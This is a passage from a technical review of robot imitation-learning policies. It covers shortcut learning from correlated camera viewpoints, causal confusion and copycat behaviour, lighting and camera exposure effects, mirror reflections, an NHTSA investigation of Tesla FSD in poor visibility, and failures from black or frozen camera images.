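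1. To identify the position in a randomly chosen recording, we need one bit for the dataset it comes from, plus the uncertainty that remains within that dataset. So H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2, where the subscripts mark the two datasets.
2. In the same way, H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2.
3. Each viewpoint occurs in only one dataset, so it reveals which dataset the recording comes from. That is worth exactly one bit. Within a dataset the viewpoint reveals nothing further, so I(u, v) = 1.
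4. If C is the sum of the four within-dataset entropies, the normalised value is 2/(2 + C/2), which equals 4/(C + 4).

With one position and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the normalised value is 1, so the policy can infer exactly where to reach from the viewpoint. With eight equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints in each dataset, C = 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, and the value falls to 4/14, or 0.29.

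In the second case, the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the object's position, since it narrows sixteen possible positions to eight. But the policy can no longer reach the object by recognising the viewpoint alone, because eight positions remain possible. Variety within each dataset makes the shortcut less useful, but does not remove the dependence between viewpoint and position.

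Overlap between the datasets can remove the dependence between position and viewpoint. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on its normalised value that falls to zero when the two datasets share all their positions and viewpoints. That bound fails if the shared values occur at different rates. Suppose both datasets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses position 1 in 90% of recordings and, independently, viewpoint 1 in 90%, while the second uses each in only 10%. The bound is 0, but the actual value is 0.32, because 82% of the recordings from viewpoint 1 also use position 1. The dependence disappears if either factor occurs at the same rates in both datasets. A team that can't vary the camera evenly can therefore remove the dependence by recording the same mix of tasks from every viewpoint.

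### Policies that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

Xing and colleagues tested three large policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in a simulator that reproduces settings from two of that collection's datasets. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a drink can. Picking up the can was a task from one dataset, and moving the spoon was a task from the other.

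A test on a physical arm is more convincing, because a simulated scene never looks quite like the original and the difference might have affected the policies' behavior. The researchers fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags lay on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials for each new pairing of instruction and viewpoint. Reviewers watched videos of the trials and scored each from 0 (the robot tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly performed the task demonstrated from that viewpoint).

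| Training data for π0 | Mean shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two bags, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

For the last row, an image-generating model redrew every left-camera image as if the right camera had taken it, and every right-camera image as if the left camera had. This remedy needs no new recordings. If the success rates cover both swapped combinations, they correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes in 20 trials. Both remedies clearly improved on the original data, but they differ by only four successes.

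In a related experiment, the researchers cut objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted in objects from the other dataset. The policies then relied less on the shortcut, both in simulation and on the real arm. Neither kind of image editing has been tested at the scale of the full Open X-Embodiment pool, where errors in the generated images could also accumulate.

Xing and colleagues tested the causes separately in controlled experiments on LIBERO, where the task was to put a bowl on a plate from one of ten starting positions. One dataset paired some positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired the remaining positions with another range. The tests reversed the pairing. They trained a diffusion policy and a small VLA from scratch and fine-tuned π0. When they widened the range of angles within each dataset, or moved the two ranges closer together, all three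 policies went from never succeeding to succeeding at least sometimes. The policies began to rely less on the camera angle before they began to succeed, so a policy can stop using this shortcut and still fail at the task.

More starting positions per dataset helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy, which had only images. Because the researchers chose camera angles around the point where behaviour changed, their results show the direction in which each change in the data affects a policy, but are weak evidence of how often shortcuts determine the outcome in ordinary datasets.

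When viewpoint and instruction predict the action equally well, a policy could follow either cue. Xing and colleagues suggest that it tends to follow the one that differs more between datasets. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to its covariance with the action. If the distance between two viewpoints' image features is ten times the distance between two instructions, the viewpoint's weight initially grows about ten times as fast. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ much more between datasets than the wording of the instructions does. The argument is exact only for the linear model, but it fits what the large policies did.

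### When the effect of an action looks like its cause

Shortcuts can come from how people assemble the data, and also from the demonstrator's own actions, which leave traces in later observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every image in which the driver is braking, so a policy that brakes only when it sees the light predicts nearly all the driver's actions correctly. On the road, however, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. If we cover the dashboard, the policy has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

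The same problem can occur with a gripper. Once the fingers begin to close in a demonstration, the wrist camera shows them partly closed while the operator is still commanding them to close. A policy could learn to give the close command only when it sees the fingers partly closed, and so never start closing them.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the picture. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this cue. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-back demonstrations, but those with the cue performed worse when they controlled the game or robot. In Pong, the policy with the cue had the lower error on held-back data. Testing on held-back recordings can't reveal the confusion because the demonstrator's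 actions produced the cue there too.

Their remedy is to train one network that can ignore any chosen combination of input factors, then let it act with different combinations and keep the one that earns the highest reward. On the two simplest tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. However, it requires inputs that separate neatly into factors, and camera images of a cluttered table rarely do.

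### Copying the previous action

A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so developers often give the policy several recent observations. These also reveal what the demonstrator has just done. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording at 20 steps a second shows ten seconds of waiting and five of driving. A policy that learns to repeat the previous action would match the demonstrator at 299 of the 300 steps (99.7%), but it would never drive off.

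Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy earlier actions when successive actions in the demonstrations are similar and the policy can infer the earlier ones from its observations. Robot recordings at 20 steps a second usually meet the first condition, and a history of hand positions meets the second. A history could show the policy how long a pause before a grasp has lasted, but the policy may learn from it to keep waiting.

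In each of six simulated control tasks, a small network predicted a policy's next action from its previous nine actions more accurately for the cloned policy than for its demonstrator. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. A cloned walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

History still helped in five of the six tasks, where policies that received two observations earned more reward than policies that received one, although most remained far below the demonstrator. The walker scored 592 with two observations and 363 with one, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. In robomimic's square-nut task, policies with memory also coped better with mixed operators. Because some tasks need history, developers can't simply remove it to avoid copying.

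Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and penalised the policy when that network succeeded. The penalty did not apply to information that also helps to predict the next action. Combined with a limit on how much information the representation could carry, the penalty raised the walker's score to 1,296. The penalty alone raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 683, although the error on held-back data became more than ten times as large. Choosing the policy with the lower error on held-back data would again have meant choosing the worse one. The method did not significantly improve results when the observations were images.

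De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment, in a realistic video game, that compared policies with and without the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it needed more interventions (2.94 on average, versus 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38).

### What newer policies and pretraining change

The problem persists in later policies. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies often perform substantially worse when given a longer history. It measures how strongly a policy's actions depend on earlier ones and divides this by the same measure for the demonstrations. A ratio above 1 indicates copying, and a ratio below 1 means that the policy uses its past actions too little. The paper's remedy is to train the policy to predict past actions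 as well as future ones, so that it learns how the two are related. The policy can also generate several action chunks and execute the one whose predicted past actions best match those the robot took.

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), however, found that predicting past actions had no clear benefit by itself across different amounts of data. With suitable settings, policies with a long history did as well as those with a short one when data were scarce, and no worse when data were plentiful. The losses reported earlier can therefore be avoided in at least some tasks.

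*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats copying as a significant challenge in driving. One remedy it describes is hiding the car's past positions in half the training examples, so that the policy has to use the road. Wen and colleagues had tried randomly deleting past observations in their simulated tasks, but it performed poorly.

Pretraining doesn't reliably protect against shortcuts either. π0 had been pretrained on a large body of robot data, but it still learned to follow the viewpoint when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on 40 new demonstrations. Developers commonly fine-tune on a few demonstrations from one room, so a robust general model can still learn a shortcut at the customer's site.

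### Knowledge the sensors do not record

Operators may react to cues that the policy never receives, as in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues. The missing cue may also be a memory, such as which drawer holds the screws, or a sound. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns while the dataset contains only images.

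In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team measured the effect with a fine-tuned π0.5 policy that had to choose which of a robot's two arms to use. When the demonstrations did not record the visual information behind the operators' choice, the policy picked the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. It picked correctly every time when trained on demonstrations in which the operators first made the robot search for the target.

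Such searching makes demonstrations longer, and the team also found that policies trained on demonstrations with needless detours reproduce about 90% of the extra path length. The team therefore recommends judging demonstrations by how efficient their movements are, while keeping those that gather information.

Recordings from a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact can prevent a policy from discovering it by trial, such as by opening one drawer, finding it empty and trying the next, even when the policy has access to its history. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows why. In its test problem, one of five levers is correct throughout a run. The demonstrator knows which one, but the learner sees only unreliable feedback after each pull.

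Let the demonstrator pull the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and let the feedback be wrong 40% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and receives negative feedback. The probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to

0.4 / (0.4 + 4 × 0.6) = 14%

But a policy trained on the recordings interprets its own pull as if the demonstrator had made it. In the recordings, a pull of lever 1 was strong evidence that lever 1 was correct. The policy therefore arrives at

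(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.6) = 86%

The learner will probably pull lever 1 again, and each pull makes it more likely to repeat it. Where this happened in the experiments, the learner stayed with its first random choice and was right in only one run in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. In the drawer example, the robot would keep returning to the empty drawer, because no recording shows an operator opening the wrong drawer and then moving on.

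Learning from recordings worked in a wider range of settings when the demonstrators made more mistakes. Letting the learner act during training, as DAgger does, worked whenever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that such interactive methods can match the demonstrator's average performance in long runs, provided the hidden fact eventually becomes clear from the history and early mistakes can be corrected. The proof does not cover a robot that knocks over a glass while searching, because the robot cannot undo that mistake. Swamy and colleagues also argue that remedies based only on recordings, including the one from Wen and colleagues, have no comparable guarantee.

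*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes influences that the demonstrator can observe from those the demonstrator cannot. For example, a worn hand controller might drift to the left for a few seconds without the demonstrator noticing. The drift pushes the arm left and also adds a leftward component to the next commands, so the recordings suggest that an arm on the left should move further left. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), Swamy and colleagues address such false links with instrumental-variable regression, an econometric method that uses only variation in the robot's state that the noise did not cause. This method did better than behaviour cloning in simulated control tasks.

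### When more data helps

Whether recording more demonstrations fixes these failures depends on which combinations the new recordings contain. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations pair each of two viewpoints with its own task. After another 1,000 with the same pairing, the viewpoint still predicts the task perfectly, so relying on it does not raise the training loss. If the team instead records 100 demonstrations with the pairing reversed, the viewpoint predicts the wrong task in 100 of 1,100 cases, and any policy that relies on it has a higher training loss.

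When de Haan and colleagues let policies see the previous action, those policies either needed many more demonstrations to match policies that couldn't see it or never caught up. In the lever problem, Swamy and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy misinterpreting its own actions, which more recordings from the same demonstrator would not correct.

More varied data can even make a policy worse. On LIBERO, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. Every viewpoint then identified a single task, and the small VLA's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

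The third object in the experiment with the two bags worked because it appeared from both viewpoints. The left camera now showed two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. If half the demonstrations use the third object, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task falls only from 1 to 0.4, yet the reviewers saw no shortcut behaviour. A modest number of well-chosen recordings may therefore be enough, even if they don't cover every combination of task and viewpoint. The comparison does not include a policy trained on the same number of extra demonstrations in the old pairings, so some of the improvement in success could come from the larger dataset.

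Recording every combination of factors is impractical, since ten tasks, ten viewpoints and ten backgrounds already make 1,000 combinations. Xing and colleagues recommend varying the factors that matter when the robot is in use and holding the others fixed. If the camera viewpoint is the same in every recording, the policy cannot use it to identify the task, but it also has no examples of what to do when someone moves the camera.

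## Changed light, glare and reflections

If the lighting stays the same in every demonstration, the policy has no examples of the table in evening sun or under a yellower bulb. The effect on the robot depends first on the camera, which may compensate for most of the change before the policy receives an image.

### What a camera does when the light changes

A camera can compensate for dim light by lengthening the exposure time, during which the sensor collects light for one frame, or by raising the gain, which multiplies the signal afterwards. Most inexpensive cameras adjust one or both automatically to keep the image's average brightness near a target.

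If the light on the table falls by a factor of 11.5, it drops by about 3.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. A camera that used a 4 ms exposure then needs 46 ms for an equally bright image. At 30 frames a second, a new frame starts every 33 ms, so the exposure can grow only by a factor of 8.3. Gain must supply the remaining factor of about 1.4.

The new image is as bright as the old one but blurrier and noisier. A gripper moving at 0.2 m/s now travels 6.7 mm during the exposure instead of 0.8 mm, and its outline blurs over that distance. The middle of the blur is 3.3 mm behind the gripper's position at the end of the exposure, compared with 0.4 mm before. The higher gain also amplifies the sensor's random noise, which makes flat surfaces look grainy. Some cameras lower the frame rate instead. A 46 ms exposure limits the camera to about 22 frames a second, so a policy that reads it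 30 times a second would sometimes receive the same frame twice.

White balance scales the red and blue channels of the image so that a grey surface looks grey under both yellowish lamps and bluish daylight. A camera with automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the image itself, so a large red box on the table can change the apparent colour of everything around it.

None of these adjustments can restore detail lost to clipping. A standard image stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and anything too bright for that range is recorded as 255. In a strong highlight on a metal can, neighbouring pixels all have this value, so any edge between them disappears. Automatic exposure may respond by darkening the whole picture. If it admits a quarter of the light to recover the highlight, a grey surface that measured 120 falls to about 64 rather than 30, because image files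 store brightness on a compressed scale, roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2.

The policy's network converts pixels into internal features and computes the action from them. Training fitted both steps to the images in the demonstrations. Blur, grain, a colour cast or a missing edge changes the features, and the policy may then misjudge the can's position by a few millimetres or fail to find it. The robot's own movements can also change the image. When a pale gripper moves into view, automatic exposure may darken the rest of the frame, including the can.

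### Four policies in a darkened room

Cowling (2026; *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux, to find out how a large drop in room light affects real policies. The policies were ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and SmolVLA, a compact VLA. An inexpensive SO-101 arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. A scene camera and a wrist camera supplied the images.

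On 5 November 2026, with the room lights on, each policy made one attempt from each of ten ball positions. The next day, Cowling switched off the lights, screened the windows and repeated the test from the same positions. The light on the workspace averaged 519 lux on the first day and 45 lux on the second.

| Policy | Successes at 519 lux | Successes at 45 lux | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
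|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The intervals for individual policies are so wide that they rule out very little. Cowling calculated that ten rollouts per condition would detect a real fall from 70% to 40% only 12% of the time, while 40 would detect it 72% of the time. The more useful combined result gives a 2.4% probability that average success fell by 20 points or more and a 19% probability that it fell by at least 10 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

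The recorded video shows that the cameras compensated for most of the lost light, which explains why so little changed. Light at the scene camera fell by a factor of 10.7, but the mean brightness of its images fell only from 161 to 156. Because the brightness scale is compressed, fixed camera settings would have given about 55. At the wrist camera, light fell by a factor of 10.2 and mean brightness fell from 162 to 130, where fixed settings would have given about 56.

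When Cowling checked the settings after the experiment, both cameras had automatic exposure and automatic white balance on, and these most likely compensated for the difference in lighting. The policies never received dark images, so the experiment tests the cameras' compensation more than the policies' robustness. Cowling ran no comparison with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference.

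The side effects in the worked example hardly appeared. Repeated frames, a sign of a falling frame rate, rose from 10% to 13% on the scene camera and from 7.5% to 9.4% on the wrist camera. Halving the frame rate would have made about 50% of frames repeats. The wrist images lost sharpness, but no more than their lower brightness would explain. However, Cowling measured sharpness on images downsampled fourfold, which could hide slight blur. Video compression had also removed most of the grain from the recordings, so the amount of noise in the images the policies received is unknown.

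Matching the light level of the demonstrations didn't guarantee matching images. At 519 lux, close to the demonstrations' level, the scene camera's images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images, but at 45 lux their colours matched closely. A lux reading describes only the light in the room. Cowling recommends comparing the brightness and colour of the images directly with those of the demonstrations.

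Cowling accidentally ran Diffusion Policy's low-light trials twice, ten minutes apart. Both runs had seven successes, but the outcome was the same at only six of the ten ball positions. Two unrelated runs with 70% success rates would match at 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of positions on average, or 5.8 out of ten. Ten pairs are too few to show that position made no difference. Across the two light levels, outcomes matched in 29 of 40 cases, compared with 23.6 expected by chance, so some positions were probably harder than others.

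The study has other limits. One person placed the ball and scored the trials, knowing which condition was running. All the low-light trials took place on the second day, and darkening the room changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its level. Cowling did not test glare, hard shadows, flicker or light brighter than in the demonstrations.

Testing how well the policy itself tolerates darkness would require locking the exposure at its training value. Apart from that test, Cowling advises leaving the camera settings as they were during recording, even if one looks wrong. For example, the scene camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains, but the building's supply was 50 Hz. Correcting the filter after the demonstrations would change the images and cause a distribution shift. Reconnecting a camera can also reset its settings without warning.

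### Changed light in simulation

Earlier studies disagree about how much light matters. As Cowling notes, Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that lighting was one of the easier changes for a real robot to handle, but in COLOSSEUM, a simulated benchmark from the same year, it was among the most damaging. Cowling suggests that cameras may explain part of the difference, because a simulator usually changes the finished image directly, while a real camera adjusts to the room's light before the policy receives an image.

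The most detailed simulated results come from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*. They took 40 LIBERO tasks and altered one of seven conditions at a time, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose and the light. There are four kinds of lighting change:

- The diffuse light changes colour, for example making every object look reddish.
- The light comes from a different direction, which alters the shading.
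- Highlights on shiny surfaces become stronger or weaker.
- The shadows of the robot and the objects appear or disappear.

A separate "sensor noise" category degrades the finished image at five strengths. It includes motion blur, out-of-focus blur, zoom blur, fog, and distortion like looking through textured glass. None of these adds the random grain that high gain produces, so a good score in this category doesn't show that a policy can cope with a dark room.

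The models have different success rates under nominal light, so the fourth column of this table divides each model's success rate under changed light by its rate under nominal light.

| Model | Nominal | Changed light | Share of nominal kept | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 6% | 19.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 35% | 17.6% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 37% | 12.2% |
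| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 62% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 72% | 51.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 85% | 79.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 85% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 88% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites together | 97.6% | 91.6% | 94% | 76.3% |

π0 scores almost seven points higher than π0-FAST under changed light, yet both keep 85% of their nominal success. UniVLA and π0 illustrate the opposite case. Their nominal scores differ by one point, but UniVLA loses 36 points when the light changes and π0 loses 15. A nominal score therefore gives little indication of how a policy will react to a different lamp.

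Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to wrist cameras. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the scene camera, lost between 50 and 72 points. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one. When the researchers blacked out only the scene camera, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. They reason that the wrist camera's close view of the object and gripper changes less with the light.

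That may not hold on a physical robot. In Cowling's darkened room, the wrist camera's images lost 19% of their brightness, while the scene camera's lost only 3%. The wrist camera was a cheaper model, and its automatic controls may have compensated less well. A second camera still gives the policy another source of information, but a team can't assume that changes in light will affect the wrist camera less.

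The mix of lighting changes also affects the scores. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 altered tasks, 2,000 in each category. They removed those that all or most of the models solved and balanced the rest across the kinds of change. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks, of which 1,142 concern light. All ten models scored higher on lighting in the final set, even though the easiest tasks were gone. Nora, for instance, rose from 31.0% to 45.7%. The balancing presumably left a milder mix of lighting changes, so lighting scores from the final benchmark aren't directly comparable with those from the original tasks.

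Researchers still use the benchmark for newer policies. *MambaAct* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare π0.5 with a version whose action-producing network is ten times smaller, and reports that the smaller version keeps its advantage. The evaluation follows the official procedure of running each altered task once. With 1,142 lighting tasks and a success rate near 85%, the 95% margin of error for one model is about two points if the tasks are independent. A gap of one or two points between two models' lighting scores could therefore be chance. Pham and colleagues ran the training three times for their main LIBERO comparison but generally once for the other tests, so differences between training runs add uncertainty.

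Training on altered scenes helps. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded LIBERO movements in scenes with changed light, viewpoints, textures and image quality, and kept more than 20,000 successful runs. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on these runs raised its score on the final benchmark from 92.7% to 94.9% for changed light and from 78.6% to 89.3% for degraded images. The same software produced the training and test scenes, with different settings, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of change it doesn't generate.

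### Several changes at once

A real change of light seldom alters only one thing. When someone switches off the lamps, the shadows move, the colours shift and the image may become blurred. If two changes acted independently, we could multiply the share of success that a policy keeps under each one. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 85.8/97.1 of its success under changed light and 76.7/97.1 with degraded images. With both, we would expect

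97.1% × (85.8/97.1) × (76.7/97.1) ≈ 68%

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, which works out as

(s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

It is zero when the losses multiply as above, and negative when the combination does more harm. The measured values were consistently negative. A policy that passes separate tests for lighting and image blur may therefore do worse than expected when the room is dim and the camera image is blurry.

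### Reflections that look like objects

A reflection can mislead a policy even in a well-exposed image. If a can stands 10 cm in front of an upright mirror, its reflection appears 10 cm behind the glass, 20 cm from the real can, with the same colour and nearly the same shape. If no demonstration included a mirror, the policy never had to learn which of the two it could grasp. A regression policy that averaged the two positions would aim at the mirror, halfway between them.

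In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a simulated benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror. They tested five trained policies, including VLAs and world action models, which also predict how the scene will develop. They used the same tasks and success criteria in four conditions: no mirrors, one mirror, two mirrors and a mirrored tabletop. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, success fell by 10.8 points for the least affected policy and 56.7 for the most affected. The largest drop in a single condition was 62.5 points, on the mirrored tabletop.

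An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the robot might fail by hitting it. To test this, the researchers replaced the mirrors with non-reflective panels of the same shape and position. Between 50% and 88% of the failures specific to mirrors involved no recorded contact between the robot and the panel. The robots' paths suggested that some reached for a reflected object and others misjudged the position of the real one. Collisions could still account for some of the remaining failures, although reaching for a reflection may itself cause a robot to hit the glass.

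π0.5 and another policy, FastWAM, also had lower overall success on a physical robot with an upright mirror and with a mirrored tabletop. This makes it unlikely that the problem comes only from the simulator's graphics. How often it matters depends on the workplace. Polished steel benches and glass doors are common in kitchens and laboratories, but their reflections are usually fainter than a mirror's, and these results don't show how faint a reflection must be before policies ignore it.

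### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Cars provide evidence from everyday use. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes of Tesla cars that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

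NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. Its closing summary of 18 March 2026, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

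On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document, which has the same title, adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also describes an update to the detection software that Tesla began developing the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that the software may fail both with and without the update.

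The alleged defect is a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA does not attribute the crashes to the data on which Tesla trained FSD. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training datasets for the software that detects poor visibility, and how often that software misses such conditions or raises a false alarm. NHTSA has not published a conclusion on these questions.

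The letter excludes conditions that the car can clear by itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. The investigation therefore concerns conditions where these measures are not enough. The system then has to recognise that its images are unreliable and warn the driver early enough to act. A car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres in the two seconds after a warning.

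Making the detector more sensitive would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of 1,000, and the detector always warns of it but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 1,000 minutes it gives one correct warning and about ten false ones, so a driver may soon start ignoring the warnings. NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

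The nine crashes don't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility. Estimating that would require a complete count of crashes and the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

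## Lost, frozen and misaligned sensors

Bad light degrades an image that is otherwise current and taken from the right place. Hardware faults can also stop the images, delay them, or leave them correct while the arm carries out its commands wrongly. We can classify these faults by what reaches the policy:

- **No image.** A cable fails or a hand covers the lens, and the policy receives a black frame.
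- **An old image.** The camera stops updating, and the policy keeps receiving the last frame.
- **An image from the wrong place.** Someone bumps the camera or remounts it at a different angle.
- **A late image.** Each frame arrives after the robot has already moved on.
- **A correct image, but wrong movements.** The calibration between camera and arm has drifted, for example, or the controller runs at the wrong rate.

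Software can detect a black or repeated frame by checking its pixels. Images from a misaligned camera look normal, and only the arm's movements reveal the fault.

### Black and frozen cameras

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of missing and outdated camera images on π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, using three LIBERO suites. In each run, they either replaced one camera's image with a black frame or repeated the frame from the moment the fault began. The other camera worked normally. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without.

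Freezing a camera's image reduced success more than blacking it out. When the fault was present from the start, π0.5 with proprioception fell from 93.1% success to 28.9% with a black scene camera and 5.8% with a frozen one. It fell to 13.1% with a black wrist camera and 3.6% with a frozen one. GR00T fell from 98.7% to 51.6% with a black scene camera and 9.3% with a frozen one, and to 12.2% with a black wrist camera and 0% with a frozen one.

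An old image can be worse than none because it shows a plausible scene that no longer exists. Suppose the wrist camera freezes when the hand is 20 cm above a can. For the first few steps the frozen image is almost correct, so the commands are too. A second later the hand may be 5 cm above the can, but the image still shows a gap of 20 cm, so the policy keeps lowering the hand. With a working camera, the can would look larger as the hand approached, and the policy would slow the hand and close the gripper.

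Suh and colleagues measured this drift as the cosine similarity between each command and the command at the same step of a normal run. Cosine similarity is 1 when two commands point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5's median similarity fell from 1.00 in the first second to −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds. A black image can change the commands at once. For GR00T without proprioception, the median in the first second was 0.50 with a black wrist camera and 0.99 with a frozen one. A monitor that checks only for sudden odd commands would therefore probably miss a freeze until the arm was well off course.

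Much of the difference between the two faults does not appear in success rates alone. The table gives results for π0.5 with proprioception on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Each row covers 150 runs with the fault present from the start.

| Camera input | Success | Runs in which another object moved over 2 cm | Runs with force above 100 N for at least 0.25 s | Runs in which a joint exceeded its speed limit |
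|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A policy that fails in most runs whether or not the wrist camera's image is frozen disturbs other objects eight times as often when it is frozen. The force figure includes the arm pressing against itself, so it doesn't measure only the danger to nearby people or objects.

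The ranking changes if the fault begins after the gripper has closed. π0.5 then succeeded in 69.3% of runs with a frozen wrist camera but in only 6.7% with a frozen scene camera. This is probably because a held object looks much the same to the wrist camera throughout the move, while the scene camera shows how far the hand still has to go. In another test that supports this explanation, Suh and colleagues gave π0.5 a current image from one camera and a ten-frame-old image from the other. Its action was closer to the one that matched the scene camera's image in 61.5% of cases while the robot carried an object, but in only 23.0% early in the task.

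Blackout can also make the robot drop an object it has already grasped. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs with a black wrist camera and 6.7% with a frozen one. GR00T dropped it in 42.7% and 6.7% of runs, respectively. A frozen image still shows an object between the fingers, which probably helps keep the gripper closed. With proprioception, the difference for π0.5 shrank to six drops against three in 150 runs, too few to establish that either fault is worse.

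### The same faults on a physical arm

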